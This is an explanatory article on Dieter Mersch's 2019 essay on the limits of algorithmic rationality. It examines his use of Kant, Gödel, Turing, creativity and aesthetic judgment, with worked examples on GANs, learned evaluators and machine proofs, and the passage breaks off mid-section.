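# Dieter Mersch's essay "Ideen zu einer Kritik 'algorithmischer' Rationalität" (2019)

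## The essay and what it means by a critique

"Ideen zu einer Kritik 'algorithmischer' Rationalität" ("Ideas for a Critique of 'Algorithmic' Rationality") is an essay by the German philosopher Dieter Mersch, published in December 2019 in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* (volume 67, number 5, pages 851–873). Mersch asks where the validity of calculation ends, and what people can and cannot come to know through algorithms. He begins with the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in formal mathematics in the 1930s, but concedes that these results do not settle the debate over minds and machines. He argues instead that knowledge depends on creativity, and that algorithms run into trouble when someone has to judge whether a new result is worth anything. He also argues that human thought works with meanings that no manipulation of symbols can simulate. Mersch presents these arguments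 as preliminary, in keeping with the word "Ideen" in the title.

Mersch studied mathematics and philosophy in Cologne, Bochum and Darmstadt. He became professor of media theory in Potsdam in 2004 and was later professor of aesthetics at the Zurich University of the Arts until he retired, according to the author's notes that the publisher Diaphanes prints with his text *Human-Machine Relationships*. The essay's bibliography reflects his training in both subjects, listing textbooks on computability as well as Kant and Heidegger. The journal placed the essay in a special section on media philosophy, the field that studies how writing, images and machines shape what people can think and know. Mersch's disagreement with that field explains much of how he sets up his question.

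### From politics to epistemology

The project goes back to *Digital Criticism* (2017), a short political polemic with the English subtitle *A Critique of "Algorithmic" Reason*. Mersch recounts how the Californian counterculture took up the small computer as a tool of emancipation, and how that hope ended with a few corporations teaching their users what to want next. He worries about hate speech, "alternative facts" and the decay of public debate. He thinks hackers and leakers offer no way out, because they fight technical power with technical means and so confirm it. He sees a similar problem with companies that use algorithms to find and delete false news, since they leave it to programming to draw the boundaries.

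Mersch argues that philosophy has twice answered a flood of unchecked claims by setting a limit. Plato and Aristotle did so against the sophists, the teachers of rhetoric who could make any case sound good. After printing was invented, people tried to secure knowledge again through experimental science and the great encyclopedias, and Kant finally restricted the scope of reason itself. Mersch concludes that the internet may require a "yet unwritten" critique of algorithmic reason. He already describes this critique as a restriction of a claim to validity, but his reasons for wanting it are social, and so are his examples: moral decisions, court judgments that depend on the particulars of a case, and irony that a statistical filter treats as literal.

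The 2019 essay keeps the restriction but drops most of the politics. Mersch confines himself to an "epistemological investigation", an inquiry into what algorithms allow anyone to know. The bibliography now features Gödel, Turing and the logicians Stephen Kleene and Alfred Tarski, and no longer includes the theorists of power and of the public sphere. An advantage of this narrower question is that its answer does not depend on how a handful of companies behave. But a theorem about formal systems cannot establish whether a court should use a risk score, so the harms that prompted the project in 2017 need a separate argument.

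Mersch develops the same ideas in three companion texts. *Kreativität und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) ("Creativity and Artificial Intelligence"), in the *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft*, is the closest to the essay in date and content. *Digital Lifes* (2020), a chapter in a volume on augmented and virtual realities, discusses many of the same ideas at greater length and returns to some of the political themes. *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, an English text from about 2020, applies the argument to computer art. The outline of the 2019 essay here is based on its published abstract and bibliography. The detail comes from the companion texts, which are named alongside the claims they support.

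### What Mersch takes from Kant

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant used "critique" to mean an inquiry into the limits within which a way of knowing is valid, rather than an attack, which is the everyday sense. He argued that human knowledge needs both something given through the senses and concepts that order it. When concepts are applied to what could never be given through the senses, there is no object to test them against.

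One example is the claim that the human soul survives death. Philosophers before Kant had argued that the thinking self is simple, so it has no parts to break into and therefore cannot perish. Kant replied that we never experience the soul as an object. The unity of the "I" in "I think" is a feature of how we think, and is not evidence of an indestructible substance. He concluded that neither the claim that the soul survives nor its denial can count as theoretical knowledge, however good the arguments sound.

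Mersch adopts this restraint. In *Digital Lifes* he traces "critique" to the Greek *krinein*, to distinguish or judge, and says that he does not mean rejection. He also follows Kant in where he looks for limits. Kant examined the capacity that produced the metaphysical systems of his day instead of counting the errors in each one. Mersch likewise examines the mathematics beneath all programs, the theory of formal systems, instead of individual programs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules in which every proof can be checked mechanically. In the creativity article Mersch calls this an *a priori* critique of foundations, as opposed to an *a posteriori* critique of empirical programs. Surveying existing software could not establish such limits, nor could a new release change them. He says they apply to every program, whether its makers hope to build a mind or only a useful tool.

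The parallel with Kant is imperfect, because in Kant's book reason examines itself, whereas Mersch denies that calculation can do this. In 2017 he attributed the capacity for self-criticism to human beings, and he still does in the later texts. His critic therefore stands outside the thing criticised, and Mersch has to explain what the critic has that the algorithm lacks.

### Algorithmic rationality, step by step

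In the creativity article, Mersch defines algorithmic rationality as an ensemble of formal operations and builds it up in stages. Grading a school essay by score illustrates each stage, though the example is not his.

The first stage is to cut the world into discrete units that do not overlap. The examiner looks at argument, evidence and language separately instead of reading the essay as a whole. The second stage, encoding, turns the units into data. The examiner gives each criterion a mark from 0 to 5, say 4 for argument, 3 for evidence and 5 for language. A function then transforms the data by rule. If argument counts double, the score is 2 × 4 + 3 + 5 = 16 out of 20.

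Mersch requires these functions to be recursive, which means roughly that a fixed procedure can build up their values from earlier results. For example, the running total starts at 0, and each step adds the next weighted mark to the total so far, giving 8, then 11, then 16. The last stage is the program, which fixes the steps so that a machine can repeat them on any pile of essays. Mersch says, somewhat loosely, that programming turns programs into "universal Turing machines". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of an algorithm, and a program corresponds to one particular Turing machine, while the universal machine can run all the others.

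In *Digital Lifes* Mersch adds that the same operations apply equally to numbers, letters, musical notes or pixels. He also treats "computable" and "decidable" as equivalent, which is correct for yes-or-no questions. With a pass mark of 10, the procedure always returns a verdict. But it replaces the question "Is this a good essay?" with "Is this number at least 10?", using criteria and weights that somebody chose before the calculation began.

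Mersch treats this algorithmic procedure as only one part of mathematics, since mathematicians also study spaces, relations and kinds of infinity, as well as problems that no algorithm solves. He mainly criticizes the assumption that the world divides completely into signs. In the creativity article, he argues that the model seems to apply without limit only as long as people make this assumption.

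### Why "rationality" and not "reason"

The 2017 English subtitle still used "reason". In *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* Mersch explains that he prefers "rationality" because it brings out the formal and "instrumental" character of the operations. The word "instrumental" points to Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of social theory, whose *Zur Kritik der instrumentellen Vernunft* ("Critique of Instrumental Reason") is in the 2019 bibliography. Horkheimer described a form of reason that finds efficient means to given ends but can no longer judge whether those ends are good. The grading formula fits this description because it applies its weights without error but has no step for evaluating whether argument should count double.

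Horkheimer still called this reduced capacity "reason". Mersch does not, and so builds part of his conclusion into his vocabulary. If reason includes examining ends and methods, and algorithmic procedures by definition exclude this, then the gap between them follows from the terms. The substantive question is whether machines must always fit this definition of algorithmic procedures.

### Validity and origin

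German philosophers distinguish *Genesis* (how a claim arose) from *Geltung* (its validity, or whether it is justified). A testing company may have designed the grading formula to save examiners' wages and collect data on pupils. Those motives are a good reason for suspicion, but they do not determine whether an essay with 16 points is better than one with 12.

In *Digital Lifes* Mersch complains that cultural and media studies no longer make this distinction. Following Michel Foucault, who tied knowledge closely to power, scholars exposed the fantasies of surveillance and control in digital technology but stopped asking about validity. Mersch wants to revive that question, so *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* sets aside analyses of surveillance, of disciplinary and control societies, and of "data capitalist" value creation, though Mersch grants that they are relevant. It makes sense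 to separate whether a method works from who benefits, since a face-recognition system can serve a police state whether or not it is accurate.

His dispute with the media theorist Friedrich Kittler changed in the same way. In 2017 Mersch challenged a historical claim, arguing that the misuse of military equipment could not by itself explain the triumph of the digital, which also needed small computers and a countercultural vision. Two years later, in the creativity article, he objected to Kittler's whole approach. Kittler wanted scholars to understand digital systems through computer science, and mocked those who could not read code as illiterate. For Mersch this limits the debate to who commands the machine, since a scholar can master every programming language without ever asking what the underlying mathematics can justify.

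Mersch does not always keep the question of origin apart from the question of validity. *Digital Lifes* proposes to test the validity of "digitalism" by placing it in a long history of appropriation and violence. By his own distinction, such a history of origins cannot show that a calculation is invalid.

### Foundations and performance

People judge a translation program by how often it translates correctly rather than by its mathematical foundations. Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn (2020) base an objection on this in *Kommentar*, a reply from the Academy of Media Arts Cologne to *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the classical limiting results, which state that no algorithm can succeed in all of infinitely many cases, imply little about what one learning algorithm can do in the environment where it operates. They also regard the computer as a formal system under only one of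 several possible descriptions. Once a learning program runs on parallel hardware and interacts with its environment, an observer would find electrical signals but no legible formalism.

Mersch addresses scope in the creativity article, where he writes that all computation rests on the same mathematics even when it handles only finite tasks. *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* adds that neural networks are not fundamentally more powerful than Turing machines. This is right for networks running on digital computers, because training changes which function a program computes but not which functions are computable. The Cologne objection still stands, however, because the class of computable functions is enormous. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but one program might answer correctly for every case an engineer ever brings to it.

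Mersch half concedes this in *Digital Lifes*. He says the result is mathematically unspectacular, since people can work productively with algorithms until they reach the limit. Its importance is philosophical, as it counts against the doctrine that everything is calculable. Targeting this doctrine helps him, because one exception is enough to refute a universal claim, though the same exception may be irrelevant to a hospital buying diagnostic software.

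Mersch also rejects performance as a measure of intelligence. He remarks that any pocket calculator is faster and more reliable than a person, and asks what that is supposed to mean. In his view, machines win at games of combination, but human intelligence is of a different kind, so ranking the two on one scale is a category mistake. If so, no machine's success can count against his position, but he should not cite machine failures in support of it either. Yet in the creativity article he lists tasks that he thinks formal methods cannot capture: understanding a simple thought, making jokes and combining seemingly unrelated things into an insight. Anyone can test a machine on these tasks. If it passes, Mersch has to say what is still missing, and he cannot get that answer from the theory of computation.

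## What Gödel and Turing proved and what Mersch concludes from it

### Hilbert's programme

Around 1900 mathematicians found contradictions in set theory, on which they had begun to build the rest of mathematics. In the best-known one, found by Bertrand Russell, the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself exactly if it does not. In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed a way out of this "foundational crisis". Mathematicians would write their theories as formal systems and then show, by elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Hilbert also expected these systems to settle every question in their language, and he wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether a formula follows from the axioms. In *Digital Lifes* (in *Augmentierte und virtuelle Wirklichkeiten*, ed. Beinsteiner, Blasch et al., 2020), Mersch writes that the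 programme failed because mathematics could not be completely formalised. This is imprecise, since mathematicians can write nearly all their ordinary proofs in a formal system. Gödel and Turing instead ended the hope that one system would answer every question, that elementary reasoning would prove it consistent, and that a machine could decide which formulas follow from the axioms.

### Incompleteness

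Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that any formal system meeting three conditions has a sentence in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. The system must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A machine must be able to list its axioms. The system must also contain enough arithmetic, roughly the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

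Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turned "this is a proof of that formula" into a statement about numbers. He then built a sentence G that amounts to "no number codes a proof of G". If the system proved G, some number would code the proof, the system could confirm this by calculation, and it would prove the negation of G as well. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and since G asserts this, G is true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that the system does not refute G either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a modified sentence. Gödel also proved, in his second theorem, that such a system cannot prove the sentence expressing its own consistency.

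None of the conditions can be dropped. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves every sentence. Taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms would also give a complete system, but no machine can list them. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition alone has a complete set of axioms.

In the creativity article, Mersch says that every formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true sentences that it neither proves nor refutes. The word "formal" can cover the requirement that the axioms be mechanically specified, but he omits the requirement that the system be consistent. In *Digital Lifes* he is less precise and calls the truth value of these sentences undecidable, although the Gödel sentence G is true whenever the system is consistent, and the system merely cannot prove it. He also says that consistency is unprovable, without adding "in the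 same system". Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of first-order arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that goes beyond that arithmetic. Both claims make the limit look more absolute than it is. Mersch also makes it look narrower than it is by placing incompleteness in systems above second-order predicate logic, when ordinary first-order arithmetic is already incomplete.

### The halting problem

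According to the creativity article, Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can separate the computable functions from the non-computable ones. Turing asked whether a general method can tell, from a machine's description, if the machine will go on printing digits forever. The question in textbooks is now usually whether a program will ever stop, which makes the proof shorter.

Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, and after a finite time prints "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs for ever. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops.

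When D is given its own text, it loops if H prints "yes" and stops if H prints "no", so H's answer is wrong in this case either way. Therefore no program can do what H was supposed to do.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers in order and stop only if it finds a counterexample. H would settle the conjecture by determining whether this program ever stops, without any work in number theory.

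Mersch calls the halting problem and Gödel's theorems equivalent. One direction is easy to show. If a formal system proved only true sentences and settled every sentence of the form "program p stops on input x", a machine could do the job of H by listing the system's theorems until the sentence or its negation turned up. Since H cannot exist, every formal system that proves only true sentences leaves some sentences of this form undecided. This is a version of Gödel's result, but it requires that the system prove only truths, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

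The proof rules out only a single method that works for all programs. For one particular program and input, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which. Mersch therefore goes too far in *Digital Lifes* when he writes that concrete problems about concrete Turing machines remain unsolvable.

### More functions than programs

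Mersch also uses a counting argument. A program is a finite text in a finite alphabet, so one can put all programs in a single list, the shorter ones first. No list can hold all functions, even if they only assign a 0 or a 1 to each whole number. Suppose a list begins with these three:

| Function | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| f₃ | 0 | 0 | **0** |

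The digits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0. Swapping each digit gives 1, 0, 1, the start of a function that differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2 and from f₃ at 3. The full function, g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n), differs from every function on the list. There are thus uncountably many functions but only countably many programs, so most functions have no program.

Mersch infers from this that no algorithm can settle what is computable. That conclusion needs the argument about H and D, because counting shows only that non-computable functions exist and doesn't identify an unsolvable problem. The counting argument also applies to people as well as machines. Human definitions are finite texts too, so most of these functions have no definition that anyone could write.

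### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel considered what his theorem implies about the mind. Suppose a machine could list exactly those arithmetical sentences that human mathematicians could ever prove if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes. If the list is consistent, the first theorem gives a sentence that the machine can neither prove nor refute, and so no human could either. Gödel concluded that either the mathematical mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable, or both. He was inclined to believe that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think his theorem established this.

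The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. If someone proposes a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, Lucas can construct the machine's Gödel sentence G and see that G is true. The machine cannot prove G, so Lucas concluded that he is not that machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*.

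The usual reply is that G is true only if the system is consistent. Lucas can prove "if this system is consistent, then G", but the system can prove that as well. To conclude G, he has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is a model of his own mind, he has to know that he would never accept two statements that contradict each other. People are poor judges of this. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Russell found a contradiction in them. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if I am a machine, I cannot know which one. Lucas answered him a year later, and the dispute has continued.

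Mersch does not side with Lucas. In the creativity article he writes that logic proves neither that artificial intelligence has a definite limit nor that it has none. He calls this a further "undecidability", but the term is figurative here, since nobody has proved that the dispute cannot be settled. In *Digital Lifes* he recalls Turing's reply to the mathematical objection, that machines may have limits but nobody has shown that human beings are free of them. Mersch adds, correctly, that nobody has shown human limits and machine limits to be the same, so the question remains open.

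Still, Mersch considers the thesis that thinking is computation "highly improbable", because he sees no way to reconstruct meaning, embodiment or the social character of knowledge in computational terms. He compares it with Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Neither thesis has a proof, but he considers Church's probable.

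The contrast has some basis. In the 1930s, logicians defined calculability in several very different ways and then proved the definitions equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured the idea. Nothing comparable supports a computational account of meaning. But the lack of a reconstruction so far is weak evidence that none is possible, and Mersch gives no way to estimate the probability. More importantly, none of his three grounds comes from Gödel or Turing. A reader who rejects those grounds can accept every theorem in this section and still believe that thinking is computation.

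### Turing's dissertation and the oracle

Mersch says in *Digital Lifes* that his main idea is to turn the theorems around. He asks what makes it possible to construct formal systems in the first place, rather than using the theorems directly against artificial intelligence. For an answer he goes to *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, the dissertation Turing wrote at Princeton in 1938. Turing wanted to "avoid as far as possible the effects" of Gödel's theorem by building a sequence of ever stronger systems. According to Mersch, no machine can carry out the step from a system L to its successor L′. He says that Turing spoke of an "oracle" here, which Mersch understands as an intuition or creative leap.

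Turing's text does not support this reading. The simplest way to strengthen L is to add the sentence "L is consistent", which L cannot prove if it meets Gödel's conditions. Writing this sentence takes no insight, because given a program that lists the axioms of L, another program can produce the formula "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms" and append it. Turing used a stronger addition, with an axiom for every formula F stating that if L proves F, then F. A machine can write these axioms too, and Turing requires the passage from a system to its successor to be "an effective procedure". In the creativity article, Mersch also describes L as already complete, which would leave nothing to add, whereas Turing calls each system only "more complete" than the one before.

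The difficulty comes after L, L′, L″ and so on, when Turing combines all their theorems into a system L_ω and starts again from there. The index ω is the first infinite ordinal, and the ordinals ω + 1, ω + 2 and beyond continue the count. A machine can work only with finite texts, so each stage needs a notation. For a stage like ω, the notation contains a program that lists the stages below it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a uniform mechanical way of assigning a formal system to each such notation.

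Some formulae look like notations for ordinals but stand for none, and Turing proved that no general method can tell them from genuine notations. If one could, a machine could list all the genuine notations, and joining them together would give a notation for a larger ordinal than any on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* describes a circular notation for which the system at that stage includes its own successor. The system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Turing accordingly treats recognising which formulae represent ordinals as the non-mechanical part of an ordinal logic.

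His best result shows how much this recognition involves. For any true sentence stating that all numbers pass some mechanical check, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose system proves the sentence. For Goldbach's conjecture, the notation contains a program that tests the even numbers in turn and lists the ordinary finite stages as long as every test succeeds. If a test ever failed, the program would list a circular stage, which would make the system at stage ω inconsistent. The system at stage ω + 1 has an axiom stating that the system at stage ω is consistent, so it can prove that no test fails. But to know that the notation is a good one, a mathematician must already know that no test fails. Turing called the theorem "of no value" for this reason, remarking that a proof of Fermat's last theorem obtained in this way would really assume that Fermat's last theorem is true.

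In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman extended Turing's method to every true sentence of arithmetic. He used stronger axioms, each of which covers all numbers n at once: if the system proves F(n), then F(n) holds. The machine still adds these axioms by rule, and the method remains circular: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising the right notation is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. The mathematician Philip Welch, who gives the background in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, describes Turing's own results as equivocal and perhaps disappointing to Turing himself.

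Mersch's footnote in the creativity article cites pages 161 and 172, but only page 161 deals with the sequence of systems. On page 172 Turing introduces the oracle, an unspecified means of answering every question of a certain kind in number theory, and says only that it "cannot be a machine". To find problems that stay unsolvable even with the oracle's help, he adds it to an ordinary machine and shows, by his 1936 argument, that the new machines cannot solve the corresponding problem about themselves. If human intuition were an oracle in this sense, a machine equipped with it would still be unable to solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind.

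### What survives of the leap

Part of Mersch's point holds without the oracle. Turing concluded that no formal logic eliminates the need for intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgments that do not result from conscious reasoning. Mersch is also right that there are many ways to proceed, because two notations for the same ordinal can yield systems with different theorems. A mathematician who accepts a new notation, or accepts that L is consistent, relies on a judgment that L does not supply.

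It is less clear that this judgment is creative. Mersch compares it to Kant's reflective judgment, which deals with a particular case when no rule is available, and he concludes that only aesthetics can account for the leap. Yet a notation either stands for an ordinal or does not, so the mathematician has to find the correct answer rather than invent one. Mersch also reports in *Digital Lifes* that Turing credited intuition with an intrinsic arbitrariness. But Turing was describing how the shares of intuition and ingenuity vary from one mathematician to another, and he wrote that a formal logic removes this arbitrariness.

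A machine could also judge which notations are good, if it is allowed to be wrong. Turing proved that no mechanical method recognises all and only the good notations. His proof does not rule out a program that is usually right, and he claims no more than that for human intuition, whose judgments he calls often but by no means always correct. To show that creative thinking needs error, Mersch quotes Turing's later remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Turing was answering the objection based on Gödel's theorem, and he added that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

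Mersch also cites John von Neumann, who said that one can build an automaton to do anything that can be done, but not one that tells you whether it can be done. Mersch likens this to a fairy who grants wishes without saying what to wish for, a comparison that also appears in *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*. But von Neumann was restating the halting problem, which is a factual question with a yes-or-no answer. Theorems about programs are not relevant to what is worth wishing for, because that is a question of value.

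### Searching for proofs

A formal system that cannot decide some sentences still proves infinitely many others, and a machine can list all of these. It generates every string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a correct proof, and prints the last line of those that are. Every theorem of the system eventually appears. In his dissertation, Turing used this fact to set ingenuity aside, writing that patience replaces it when such a list is available.

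With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, far too many for any computer to check. A practical program has to guess which steps are promising, as mathematicians do, and Gödel's and Turing's results don't prevent it from guessing well. When a machine finds a hard proof from accepted axioms, as AI systems now do, the theorem was already on the list of those provable from the axioms, so the proof contradicts neither incompleteness nor the unsolvability of the halting problem. However, the list does not rank theorems by interest, and most of them are as dull as 1 + 1 = 2. Turing noted that he was leaving aside the "most important faculty", which distinguishes topics of interest from others.

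## Creativity and the judging of new ideas

Mersch builds his main argument on the faculty that Turing left aside, the ability to tell interesting topics from dull ones. The fullest version is in *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*. Mersch lists four claims there, ending with the claim that creativity makes algorithmic thought possible but cannot itself be turned into an algorithm. Together with the reasons he goes on to give, they amount to this:

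1. All thought, even a formal proof, needs imagination.
2. Creativity is more than producing something new.
3. A new thing counts as creative only if someone can judge that it is not trivial.
4. No rule given in advance settles that judgment.
5. Therefore no algorithm can make it.

The conclusion is supposed to follow from 2, 3 and 4. The claim about imagination extends the conclusion beyond art, because if even a proof needs imagination, calculation depends on something it cannot supply.

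Almost everyone agrees that creativity is more than newness. If you toss a coin a hundred times, you will almost certainly get a sequence of heads and tails that nobody has tossed before, since there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. Mersch calls this kind of result a "trivial novelty".

The requirement of judgment is less clear. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. If his work was already creative in 1866, creativity cannot depend on recognition. Mersch sometimes writes as if it did, but he only needs the weaker claim that someone could have judged the work correctly. But a machine that produces ideas and a person who picks out the good ones would together meet this requirement. To deny that the machine is creative, Mersch also has to require that whoever creates be able to evaluate, and he does so when he writes that every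 *creatio* includes a moment of *reflectio*.

### Imagination and judgment in Kant

In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant gave imagination the task of holding perceptions together. Someone who draws a line in thought has to keep the earlier parts in mind while adding the next, or they would never have a whole line. Imagination also connects concepts with what the senses supply. The concept of a triangle covers triangles of every shape, but a triangle on paper has only one, so Kant introduced the schema, a procedure for producing an image that fits a concept.

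Mersch argues that imagination makes schemata possible but is not itself one of them, and so goes beyond all formalism. Kant supports him only in part, because Kant describes a schema as a rule, and much of what imagination does in Kant's book therefore follows rules. Some parts of mathematics also don't need imagination. A machine can check a formal proof line by line, and by listing theorems mechanically it would eventually find every proof. Mersch's claim is more plausible for the earlier work of choosing axioms, inventing a notation and deciding what to ask. But then it is a claim about how formal systems arise, and Mersch himself insists on separating origin from validity.

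Kant has a better argument for Mersch's purpose. A doctor may know all the rules of medicine and still fail to see that one of them applies to the patient in front of her. If she needed a second rule to tell her when to apply the first, she would need a third rule for the second, and so on without end. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught through rules. The regress shows that applying a rule cannot always mean consulting another rule, but it does not show that whatever ends the regress is beyond a machine. A pocket calculator adds without consulting a rule about how to apply the rules of addition, because its circuits go from one state to the next.

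In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished two ways of judging. In determining judgment, a person applies a given rule to a case, as when an examiner with a pass mark of 10 passes an essay that scored 16. In reflective judgment, the person starts with only the case. Someone who calls a rose beautiful cannot prove it from a definition of beauty, yet still expects others to agree. Kant also saw that originality is not enough for art, since there can be "original nonsense", and so required that the works of a genius also serve as models for others. Mersch similarly requires a creative thing to be more than new.

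Kant would have objected to Mersch extending reflective judgment to the inventive leap in mathematics. He denied that even Newton was a genius in Kant's sense, because Newton could show others every step he had taken, whereas Homer could not show how his ideas had come together. So Kant's account of taste cannot by itself establish that mathematical discovery has no rules.

### Formulas for beauty and Boden's criteria

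Mersch uses several attempts to write down a rule for aesthetic value as test cases. The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed the measure M = O/C, where O is the order in an object and C its complexity. A vase with order 6 and complexity 4 scores 1.5. Adding ornament that doubles the complexity without adding order halves the score to 0.75. The German philosopher Max Bense later replaced order with redundancy and complexity with information. Mersch objects that neither formula has well-defined units, and that both favour what is easy to recognise.

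The computer artists who drew on these ideas in the 1960s still judged their results by eye. Georg Nees programmed a plotter to draw lines and squares from random numbers, but stopped it when the result became too chaotic. Frieder Nake conceded in 2012 that his attempts to measure beauty had failed, and wrote that "human values are different from instrumental measures". These failures are evidence that a short formula will not capture aesthetic value, but they are weaker evidence against procedures that do not begin with a formula.

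In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before, and she thought the deepest kind of creativity changes the rules of a field, so that people can think what they previously could not. Mersch objects that her account is circular because she explains novelty with words such as "new", "different" and "for the first time". He also says that she leaves open what counts as valuable.

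The charge of circularity is weak. One can define surprise without mentioning creativity, for example as low probability given what came before. Ten heads in a row are surprising in this sense, with a probability of 1 in 1,024. But any other specific sequence of ten tosses is equally improbable, which is why Boden needs value as well. Mersch's objection about value is stronger. Boden's definition can leave value to people who know the field, just as the definition of a champion leaves the scoring to each sport, but a programmer who wants to build a creative machine still has to find out what to compute.

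### "Edmond de Belamy"

In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred picture of a fictional gentleman, for $432,500. The French group Obvious had made it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. According to *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, the group trained them on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century.

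One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture. The other, the discriminator, receives either a real portrait or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Suppose it gives a real portrait 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. In the standard design, the discriminator's score is then log 0.9 + log (1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this score and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator can no longer tell real portraits from generated ones, it gives both 0.5 and the score falls to about −1.39. Mersch writes that both networks receive the same material. However, the generator never receives the portraits and improves only through the discriminator's estimates.

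Mersch concludes that "discriminating is not the same as judging", and for this system he is right. The score measures how well generated pictures pass for members of the training set, not whether they are worth looking at. A perfect generator would produce portraits indistinguishable from the old ones, so the training works against a new style. People chose the 15,000 training portraits and the results worth showing, and bidders decided what one of those results was worth.

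But the engineers trained the discriminator to detect generated pictures, so its failure to judge art is no surprise. A network trained on people's judgments of value is a harder case for Mersch's argument.

### Judging without a stated rule

The argument is weakest where it moves from "no rule given in advance" to "no algorithm", because the meaning of "rule" changes. In Kant's sense, a rule is a criterion that someone can state and then apply to a case, while in computing it is whatever program fixes the machine's next step. A judge may have no such criterion even though a program produces the verdicts.

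To train a learned evaluator, its makers collect pairs of works and record which one people preferred. In a common design, the network gives each work a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one work to the other. With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If they preferred the second, training adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap. The makers never specify what makes a work good. Kant thought that people acquire taste in a partly similar way. He wrote that taste especially needs examples of what has long won approval, because no precepts can determine it.

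*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an evaluator of this general type for research papers. It was trained on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, with the more cited paper in each pair treated as the better one. The newsletter article *AI is officially generating better research ideas than us* gives its accuracy as 80.6%, compared with 75.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, a general model without this training. Citations are an imperfect proxy for quality, since researchers also cite papers for being useful, famous or wrong. But the programmers built a machine that often predicts which papers will be influential without having to state what makes them so.

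Mersch also argues for his conclusion more directly, saying that judgment cannot be part of a mathematical model because judgment creates the conditions for the model. This does not follow either. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, creates the conditions for other programs to run, and it is itself a program.

Taken literally, the conclusion is false for any finite set of cases. For example, there are only finitely many black-and-white pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If each has a correct verdict, there is a program that lists every verdict, although nobody could write it. Only an infinite class of questions can be uncomputable, as in the halting problem, and Mersch has not specified such a class of aesthetic questions or proved that it is uncomputable.

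Mersch does not discuss evaluators of this kind in either text, but he would probably reply that they predict verdicts that other people have already reached. He writes that judgment comes after the event and becomes plausible through its defence, and that important art changes the terms in which people judge it. An evaluator trained on every picture that critics admired before 1915 would presumably have given a low score to Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square*, painted that year. A critic could have argued that the old standards no longer applied, and others could have argued back.

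This reply has some force against an evaluator whose training has ended. But critics in 1915 had also formed their taste on older pictures, and many of them rejected Malevich. They changed their minds as they saw and read more, and engineers can retrain a network too. The remaining demand is that a judge give reasons and be able to revise the standards. This may well be reasonable, but it is a different argument, because it depends on what it takes to understand a reason and no longer on the absence of a rule.

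### Machine proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing people into two groups to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A known method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard, which means that almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it.

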